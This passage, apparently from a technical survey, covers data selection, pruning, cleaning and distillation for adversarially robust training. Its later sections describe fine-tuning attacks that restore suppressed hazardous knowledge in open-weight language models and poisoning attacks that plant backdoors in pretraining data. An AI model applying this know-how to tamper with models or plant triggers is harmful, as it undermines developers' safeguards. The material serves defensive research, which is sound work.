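2. Run the reference model once on every training example and store its loss.
3. At each training step, draw a large random batch and compute the current network's loss on each example.
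4. Subtract the stored reference loss from the current loss.
5. Update the weights on the examples with the largest differences, by default the top tenth of the batch.

The score is therefore

L(f_θ(x), y) − L(f_ref(x), y)

where f_ref is the reference model. The invented figures below show how it treats three kinds of example.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
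| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Selection by loss would choose the mislabeled example first, whereas RHO-LOSS chooses the third example, because a model that never trained on it can still predict its label. Mindermann and colleagues derived the RHO-LOSS score as an approximation of how much training on an example would reduce the loss on the holdout set.

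The reference model doesn't have to be very accurate. For Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, it was a ResNet-18 with 62% accuracy, trained on a tenth of the data. One such model was enough for 40 training runs across five architectures. If there are no extra data for training a reference model, two reference models can each train on half of the training set and score the other half.

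On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy. With a ResNet-50, it also raised final accuracy from 70% to 72%. But each step takes about 4.3 times as much compute, because scoring ten candidates for every example chosen adds ten forward passes to the equivalent of three used to train on that example. The 18-fold saving in steps therefore becomes a fourfold saving in compute, before counting the reference model. Mindermann and colleagues reported a 2.7-fold saving with the reference model included.

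On clean data, the same method can use more compute than it saves. RHO-LOSS reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 39 epochs instead of 79, but at 4.3 times the compute per step, it would use about twice as much compute in total. Training could still finish sooner because other machines can score the candidates in parallel. Mindermann and colleagues aimed to save time rather than compute.

*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS on language models. Its main results counted the forward passes used to select examples as part of the training budget, but not the compute for the reference model, which many runs can share. RHO-LOSS lost its advantage over ordinary training when the latter's learning rate decayed fully by the end of the budget.

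### JEST

JEST, the method of Evans and colleagues, scores whole batches by the same difference in losses. Their models learn to match each image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch, so a pair's difficulty depends on what else is in the batch. A photo of a spaniel is easy to match among captions about cars but harder among captions about other dogs.

JEST builds each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs from a pool that can be five times as large. It chooses the batch in 16 groups. Before picking the next group, it rescores the remaining candidates against the pairs already chosen. The baseline was SigLIP, an image-and-text model trained on 40 billion examples, counting repeats.

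| Method | Training examples | Compute per step | Total compute | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 100% | – |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 233% | 23% | +2.8 points |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 110% | 11% | +0.9 points |

The plus signs mark versions whose reference model was trained on a larger curated dataset. Flexi-JEST++ scores the candidates at lower resolution and trains on half of each batch at that resolution, which removes most of the overhead. Its average gain came from tasks that match images with captions. On ImageNet, its accuracy without task-specific training was 0.9 points below SigLIP's.

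These totals leave out the training of the reference model, which used 5 billion examples. At the ordinary compute per example, that adds about 12.5% of SigLIP's compute. Flexi-JEST++ would then use about 24% of SigLIP's compute instead of 11%, unless several runs shared the reference model. The per-step figures also assume that the reference model's outputs for all candidates are already stored. Otherwise, a full-resolution JEST step takes four times the compute of an ordinary one.

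### Pruning ImageNet without a reference model

Wu and colleagues avoided the reference model with Partial Forward Blocking (PFB), which passes each image through the first layers of the network being trained and compares the resulting features with 64 running averages of earlier images. Images in crowded regions of this feature space are probably redundant, so PFB usually drops them before they reach the deeper layers, where most of the computation would take place.

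The table shows the results on ImageNet with 40% of the images pruned. The last column gives the total processor time on four graphics cards.

| Method | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 76.4% | 55.6 hours |
| EL2N | 71.5% | more than 96 hours |
| InfoBatch (prunes by loss) | 76.5% | 40.7 hours |
| PFB | 76.9% | 37.1 hours |

PFB cut training time by a third, and accuracy rose by half a point. EL2N took longer than training on all the data, because computing its scores took more time than pruning saved. InfoBatch came close to PFB with a much simpler score, so a large part of the saving comes from avoiding slow scoring.

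PFB and RHO-LOSS both beat random selection, although PFB favours rare images and RHO-LOSS tends to avoid them. Differences between the datasets may explain why both approaches work. A rare image is often a useful variation in a carefully labelled set such as ImageNet, but is more likely to be a mistake in a web collection.

In *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) point out that most pruning methods need a full training run to compute their scores, so pruning saves no time if the model is trained only once. They scored a small part of the dataset and estimated the other scores from similar examples. On reduced-size ImageNet images with half the data pruned, full scoring gave 59.1% accuracy in 1,367 minutes. The fastest estimate took 581 minutes and gave 58.5%, no better than random pruning at 58.6%. A slower estimate reached 58.9% in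 829 minutes.

All these results are for unmodified inputs, so the gains are in training speed and sometimes clean accuracy. Selection might reduce robustness to distribution shift. If a group is rare in the holdout set, RHO-LOSS may train on it less, and the network would do worse wherever that group is common. Mindermann and colleagues raised this concern about minority groups but did not test it.

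### Attacking only some of the examples

As counted earlier, a ten-step PGD attack takes the equivalent of 20 forward passes per image, and the weight update takes three. The table compares the average compute per image for four ways of spreading the attack over a batch, excluding the compute used to select examples.

| Images attacked | Images used for the update | Attack | Update | Total | Saving |
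|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Perturbed images only | 20 | 3 | 23 | – |
| Half | Perturbed half and clean half | 10 | 3 | 13 | 43% |
| Half | Perturbed half and clean copies of all | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 37% |
| A quarter | Perturbed quarter and clean copies of all | 5 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 62% |

Halving the number of attacks therefore saves less than half of the total, because the weight updates still have to be computed.

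BulletTrain, an early method from 2021, predicted which examples lay near the decision boundary and spent most of the attack steps on them. Its developers reported that this made TRADES about twice as fast on CIFAR-10. In 2022, Dolatabadi and colleagues proposed coreset selection for adversarial training. A coreset is a small, weighted subset whose combined gradient approximates that of the whole dataset. For example, if 100 similar images have nearly the same gradient, one of them with a weight of 100 can replace them all. The subset needs regular updates because the gradients change during training.

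Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch and also trained on clean copies of the whole batch. They tested two ways of choosing the quarter. The first samples images with probability roughly proportional to 1/|margin|, so an image with a margin of 0.5 is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 6. Images that the network gets wrong by a wide margin are also unlikely to be chosen, which should keep out many mislabelled images. The second favours images whose gradients agree with the batch average. Both methods choose at random for the first two epochs, because the early scores are unreliable.

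The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 are as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Attack on all images | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Attack on a random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Attack on a quarter, chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Attack on a quarter, chosen by gradient agreement | 73.5% | 32.2% |

Choosing images by margin scored 2.2 points higher than attacking all images, while choosing them by gradient agreement did little better than choosing at random. On MNIST, choosing by margin and attacking all images were almost equal, at 91.3% and 91.1%.

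The claimed saving is less clear. Ye and colleagues report up to 50% less adversarial computation in one place and up to a threefold reduction in another. Training on CIFAR-10 took 199 minutes instead of 256, a saving of 22%, while the count above implies a 62% saving in compute. Part of the difference may come from computing the scores and from small attack batches that leave a graphics card partly idle.

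The margin method's robustness results also need a stronger test, because the method beat a weak baseline under an attack that may have been weak too. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their evaluations, but their result tables contain only PGD, which left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 11.6% accuracy. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) used the same architecture and the same budget of 8/255, and its PGD attack, with 40 steps and five restarts, reduced an undefended network to 0%. Ordinary adversarial training in *MemLoss* kept 48.2% accuracy under that attack, about ten points more than the fully attacked baseline of Ye and colleagues.

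The 2.2-point lead from choosing by margin might not hold under AutoAttack. Mahdi and colleagues also tested MART, a method that gives extra weight to examples the network gets wrong. MART beat TRADES by 52.7% to 51.7% under PGD but lost by 47.2% to 48.8% under AutoAttack. Emphasising difficult examples can improve results against PGD more than against other attacks, and choosing by margin might do the same. Its ten-point lead over random choice is more likely to hold.

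Removing examples from the training set saves the computation needed to attack them and to update the network on them. Schmidt and colleagues pruned a quarter of CIFAR-10 before adversarial training, using a score based on how much the network's confidence in the correct class varied during an earlier run. Robust accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 48.0% after random pruning. Pruning with estimated scores gave 50.4%. They did not list a result for the full dataset alongside these, so the comparison does not show how much pruning reduced robustness.

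The scoring run adds proportionally less computation here than in ordinary training. If it uses only clean images and lasts as many epochs as adversarial training, it adds three units per image to each epoch. Pruning a quarter of the images saves 5.75 of the 23 units, for a net saving of about 12%. Careful selection mattered less with a much larger set of two million synthetic images. When half were pruned, robust accuracy was 63.6% using estimated scores and 63.1% using random pruning.

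### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

Adversarial training normally discards each perturbation after one update and starts again from a nearly clean image in the next epoch. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2020 that this wastes work, because adversarial examples transfer well between versions of a network from neighbouring epochs. Their method stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch, so even one step per epoch can build up a strong attack over time. If the next epoch crops or flips the image differently, the method must transform the stored perturbation to match.

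The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.3, shows how a stored perturbation loses strength and how a new step restores some of it. Its worst perturbation was (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3). If another epoch of training changes the weights to (1.5, 0.4, 0.5), the stored perturbation lowers the score by 0.45 − 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.48, while the new worst perturbation would lower it by 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72. The stored perturbation's second component now raises the score because its weight has changed sign.

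One attack step of size 0.1 from the stored perturbation moves the second value from +0.3 to +0.2 and leaves the others at their limits. The score then falls by 0.52, compared with 0.24 for the same step from the clean input. Reuse therefore gives a much stronger attack for the same compute, though not the worst case. If the weights change quickly, the stored perturbation can become a poor starting point. In the extreme case, where the examples never change, Rivas and Frank found that training made their models easier to attack.

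An epoch with a single attack step takes about five units per image instead of 23, a 4.6-fold reduction. Zheng and colleagues reported 12 to 14 times less training time for comparable robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Replacing a ten-step attack with a one-step attack cannot explain all of that reduction, so there must also be other differences, such as fewer epochs or a longer attack in the baseline.

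MemLoss, the method of Mahdi and colleagues, reuses old examples to improve robustness instead of saving time. It runs the full ten-step attack in every epoch and adds a term to the TRADES loss:

β′ · KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x″)) · (1 − p_y(x″))

Here x″ is the adversarial example from the previous epoch, p_y(x″) is the network's current probability for the correct class on it, and β′ sets the weight of the term. The last factor shrinks the penalty when the network already handles the old example well. The term is meant to stop the network from becoming vulnerable again to old perturbations while it adapts to new ones. In a small two-dimensional example, Mahdi and colleagues saw this vulnerability return within one epoch.

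The table gives the results for ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.8% (82.9%) | 22.0% (54.3%) | 49.7% (90.5%) |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 49.8% (83.1%) | 24.2% (56.8%) | 51.6% (90.1%) |

Robust accuracy rose by one to two points, while clean accuracy improved on CIFAR-100 and changed little elsewhere. Mahdi and colleagues chose each method's best epoch by its robustness on the test images, so all the figures may be slightly too high. Examples from the previous epoch worked better than a longer history, as one would expect if perturbations become less useful with age. The old examples need no new attack, but training on them adds about three units per image, which raises the total for a TRADES iteration from 27 units to about 30.

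## Cleaning, rewriting and filtering the training set

Selecting examples changes how often a network trains on each one without altering the examples. Researchers can also change the data itself by rebuilding images, correcting labels or deleting documents. These changes can directly affect robustness because the patterns and labels in the training set determine what the network learns to rely on.

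### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples can come from real patterns in the data rather than flaws in training. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature with an average of zero, the feature is useful if

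E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it still points to the correct class after the worst permitted perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a picture is on average 0.005 above the midpoint for cats and 0.005 below it for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single value identifies the animal only 51% of the time, but the average of all the values does so 92% of the time. If an attacker lowers every value in the cat pictures by 0.009, accuracy on them drops to about 13%. A person probably wouldn't notice the pattern or the attack. Ordinary training uses such a feature because it lowers the loss.

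To test whether non-robust features cause the vulnerability, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set without them, as far as they could:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image x, choose another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values as x in the robust network's last hidden layer.
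4. Store the result with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The robust network classifies an image using the values in its last hidden layer as features. Step 3 copies these features from x. The other features come mostly from the starting image, whose class is unrelated to the new label, so they don't help predict it.

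The table gives results under ℓ2 attacks. The cat example's perturbation has a length of 0.5, the larger of the two budgets. Changing every value by 8/255 would give a length of about 1.74, so both budgets are small by comparison.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
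| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| The same, starting from random noise | Ordinary | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave the new network some robustness, although it never trained on adversarial examples. Training on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features gave almost no robustness, so the rebuilding process alone cannot explain the gain. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture. Ilyas and colleagues tried attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps, and accuracy under the smaller perturbation budget levelled off at about 48%.

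The method requires a network that is already robust, and that network is far more robust than the new one. Rebuilding each image with 1,000 gradient steps also takes about as much computation as 2,000 forward passes, or 118 epochs of the seven-step adversarial training that produced the first network. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about what causes adversarial examples than as a practical way to prevent them.

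### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. They perturbed each training image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a cat labelled "deer" still looked like a cat to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

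| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets on CIFAR-10, a network that learned nothing useful would score about 10%. The second version is a harder test because every cat is labeled as a deer, and a network that relied on visible features would give the cats in the test set that label too. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means the tiny perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

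This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks can pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

Gabriel Goh questioned how far the explanation applies. He pointed out that a perturbation might add a little of the target class's robust features, and he found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. It cannot easily explain the other version, in which the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition is too broad, because a combination of robust and useless features can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that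 networks would not have generalised from the perturbed images if the features in those images had been such combinations.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Some adversarial examples therefore do not rely on useful features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples could have other causes and claimed only that non-robust features are one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

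In a simplified setting, Ilyas and colleagues calculated how adversarial training reduces a classifier's reliance on non-robust features. Each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, and the classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget replaces each variance s with the larger value

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c depends on the budget. Suppose two independent features have means of 1 and 0.1 for the positive class, the opposite means for the negative class, and variances of 1 and 0.0025. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 40. With c = 0.1, adversarial training gives weights of about 0.84 and 0.85. Clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to 86%, because the classifier makes less use of the more predictive feature. But under an attack of length 0.2, accuracy rises from 9% to 79%.

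### Why wrong labels help an attacker

A flexible network can fit a mislabelled training image and still classify nearly all new images correctly. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, showed that it can harm robustness much more than accuracy on clean images. A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies a region around that training image, which may be very small. New images rarely fall inside this region, but an attacker can alter a nearby image so that it does.

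Their first theorem makes this precise. Suppose the data lie in k equally likely balls of radius ρ, each containing images of only one class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If every ball contains at least one mislabelled training image, then every image in the balls is within 2ρ of a wrong answer for any classifier that fits all the labels. This happens with probability at least 1 − p once the number of training examples reaches

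(k/η) · ln(k/p)

With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and p = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough, about 760 of them mislabelled. Clean accuracy could still be close to 100%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2ρ would be zero. More data with the same share of errors would not help a classifier that still fits every label, because even more regions would contain a mislabelled image.

The theorem matters in practice only if images lie close together compared with the attacker's budget. Sanyal and colleagues also noted that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised label errors alone would make them. In their MNIST experiments, networks that fitted every training label became more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels increased.

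Networks trained adversarially or with TRADES did not fit all their training labels. The researchers inspected these training errors by hand and found that some were on mislabelled images, in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Others were on correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a rare kind of dog. Robust training thus avoids memorising some wrong labels but also fails to learn some unusual examples, which partly explains its lower clean accuracy.

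Correcting the labels is not enough to make an ordinarily trained network robust. Sanyal and colleagues identified a second cause of adversarial vulnerability, which is that ordinary training tends to produce simple decision boundaries. More detailed labels, such as dog breeds instead of just "dog", can help by making the network learn more about each class. On CIFAR-100, training on subclasses instead of broad classes raised robust accuracy.

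Later theoretical work strengthened the link between wrong labels and vulnerability, but also suggested that the type of error matters. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proved a stronger guarantee of harm for large datasets with uniformly random errors. In its experiments, human labeling mistakes did less damage than random ones. This may be because people mostly mislabel ambiguous images, while random errors also affect the clearest examples of each class. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) showed that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true relationship it is meant to learn is robust.

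*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found in controlled experiments that low-quality examples helped ordinary training but could reduce robustness in adversarial training. The examples were removed only to investigate this effect, and the paper explicitly advises against treating removal as a competing defence. A cleaning rule chosen for its effect on clean accuracy might therefore keep examples that harm robustness.

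### Distilling a dataset into a few images

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images. Unlike the distillation of a teacher network into a student, it changes the images rather than the network. An optimiser adjusts their pixels so that a network trained only on them does well on the original data. In symbols, it looks for the small set X that minimises

E[L(f_θ(X)(x), y)]

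where θ(X) stands for the weights that result from training on X, and the average is over the original data. The aim is a tiny training set that saves storage and training time, unlike the full-size sets of synthetic images that generative models can supply.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, tried to make networks trained on distilled images robust. Their method, C²R, attacks the training images during distillation and measures each one's margin after the attack. It trains first on the images with the smallest margins, because the network is most likely to fail on them. An additional loss draws the internal representations of clean and attacked images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Most of the attacks start from an earlier perturbation, which made distillation 1.4 times as fast as with multi-step PGD and lowered average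 robust accuracy by about 0.2 points.

The main tests used FGSM, PGD and three other attacks with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. C²R beat earlier distillation methods by an average of 2.8 points in robust accuracy. The table shows how its CIFAR-10 results change with larger budgets. Li and colleagues cite a later, adaptive variant for AutoAttack, so their AutoAttack figures may not be directly comparable with others.

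| Images per class | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 48.3% | 29.1% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 64.7% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 3.6% |

Fifty images per class make a training set of 500, or 1% of the original 50,000. A clean accuracy of 64.7% is substantial for so few images, but most of the robustness disappears when the perturbation budget doubles to 4/255. At 8/255, the 2.6% accuracy under PGD overstates the network's robustness, because single-step FGSM lowered accuracy to 0.9% and an attack with a different loss lowered it to 0.2%.

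Li and colleagues compared C²R with other distillation methods but not with adversarial training on the full dataset. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. That network was much larger than the three-block one used with the distilled images, so dataset size explains only part of the difference in robustness. Still, the distilled sets do not come close to replacing full adversarial training at that budget.

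### Filtering text before a language model learns it

A language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from huge collections of text. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can change its weights as well as its input. The attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of texts) to recover abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Robustness here means that the unwanted abilities stay absent despite such tampering.

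In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering documents out before pretraining keeps knowledge out of a model for longer than suppressing it afterwards. They removed biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons. The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the milder version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining, and those it classified as harmless went back into the training set.

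The strongest filter skipped this check and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The milder filter removed 5.0% in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Training runs on filtered data repeated some text to make up for the removed documents.

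The researchers tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous biology. Ordinary multiple-choice scores were misleading, because always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested whether the models could judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

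The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after the same training. This is probably because later training can quickly restore access to suppressed knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

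O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expected good training text to be harder to obtain than computation. The models they tested were text-only, had moderate ability, and lacked the usual training to follow instructions, so larger models may behave differently.

Filtered models could still use information supplied with a question, and they did well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. A filtered chatbot with a search tool could therefore make up for its missing knowledge if the information were easy to find.

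Replacing the missing knowledge with false information did not help much either. O'Brien and colleagues added synthetic documents containing deliberate errors, expecting them to make the correct facts harder to learn, but fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts because those facts come from a small number of documents. A tendency to comply does not depend on particular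 facts, and a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

### Poisoned documents and dataset size

Filtering also has to deal with poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which ordinary tests can miss because they do not contain the trigger that activates it. A larger training set dilutes the planted documents but may not make the attack harder.

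In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so diluting them with clean text gave little protection. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to create a simple backdoor. The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

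One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors somewhat, but the rate varied with how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the data. Souly and colleagues found no clear rule for how long a backdoor lasts. They also studied only simple behaviours, so the result may not hold for more complex ones.

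The finding changes what a filter must do as datasets grow. If a dataset grows twentyfold and the attacker plants the same number of documents, those documents become 20 times as rare but no less effective. A filter that removes 99% of unwanted text could still fail if the remaining 1% contained enough poisoned documents.

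## Why robust training needs more data, and what extra real data adds

Filtering, pruning and distillation all start from data that a researcher already has, which may be too little for robust training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it resisted attacks on nearly all its training images. Much of this robustness did not carry over to test images, where the network's accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under one.

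### A simple model of the problem

Schmidt and colleagues showed that the same failure can occur in a much simpler problem with two classes. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the mean of the positive class and −θ the mean of the negative class, g is independent normal noise in each feature, and σ is the size of that noise. The length of θ is √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The noise size σ can be much larger, up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

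A single labelled example is then enough to build an accurate linear classifier with weights w = yx. These weights are a very noisy copy of θ, but when the classifier scores a new example, the contributions of θ all have the same sign and add up to d, while the noise contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. The noise typically adds up to about σ²√d, which is smaller than d if σ² is well below √d.

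Under attack, the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling. An attacker with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier linear examples. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes most of them larger, whether it is positive or negative. Averaging yx over n training examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of √n, which weakens the attack.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Suppose every feature averages exactly 1 or −1, σ = 4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. One feature alone identifies the class only about 60% of the time. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the averaging classifier.

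| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.8 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 10 | 1.3 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved bounds for the general case. For budgets up to 1/4 that are not extremely small, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once

n ≥ c · ε²√d

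where c is a constant. If instead n ≤ c′ · ε²√d / log d, for another constant c′, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with √d, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples d, which would roughly double the number of examples needed.

The second bound covers every algorithm because the attack exploits uncertainty about θ that the training data do not resolve. When n is small and the examples are noisy, every entry of a learner's best estimate of θ is close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. The attack does not depend on the classifier, so it transfers from one classifier to another.

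The result depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many examples to become robust, but thresholding the features at zero undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a similar thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the later results of Ding and colleagues on black-and-white digits.

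The theorem shows only that a dataset can be large enough for clean accuracy but too small for robustness, whatever the training method. It does not imply that 55 images, or any other particular number, would make a deep network robust, because its constants are unspecified and photographs of cats are not one average cat plus independent noise. Even ordinary classification of CIFAR-10 takes thousands of images.

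Experiments with real images fit this pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and needed far more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### When more data widens the gap

Adversarially trained models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that extra data can widen this gap. They studied Gaussian and two-valued data under ℓ∞ attacks and worked out if and when more data starts to narrow the gap. They also found that the gap can widen in experiments with linear regression.

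A classifier with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature has an average of 0.9 for the positive class and −0.9 for the negative one, with noise of size 1. The attacker's budget is also 1, so an attack can more than cancel the average difference between the classes. Adversarial training chooses a weight w between −1 and 1 that maximises the average score under attack:

w · m − |w|

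where m is the average of yx over the training examples. If m is above 1, the best weight is 1, and if m is below −1, it is −1. Otherwise the best weight is zero, and the classifier has to guess. With a single example, noise often pushes m above 1. With many examples, m settles near 0.9 and the classifier ignores the feature. The table gives the clean accuracy, averaged over possible training sets.

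| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 81.5% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 50.0% |

More data makes the adversarially trained classifier better at its training objective, because the feature is useless against this attacker. It also makes the classifier worse on clean inputs.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the effect of more training data depends on the attacker's strength. More data reduces the robust model's test error when the attacker is weak and increases it when the attacker is strong. For attackers of intermediate strength, the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. These results come from simple models, but the experiments with extra CIFAR-10 and SVHN images described below mostly raised both clean and robust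 accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

With too little data, long training can also reduce robustness on test images. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or stays level even after the network has fitted every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy can fall during adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues using a common schedule, which cuts the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of the weight updates) after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving.

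This robust overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Threat model | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
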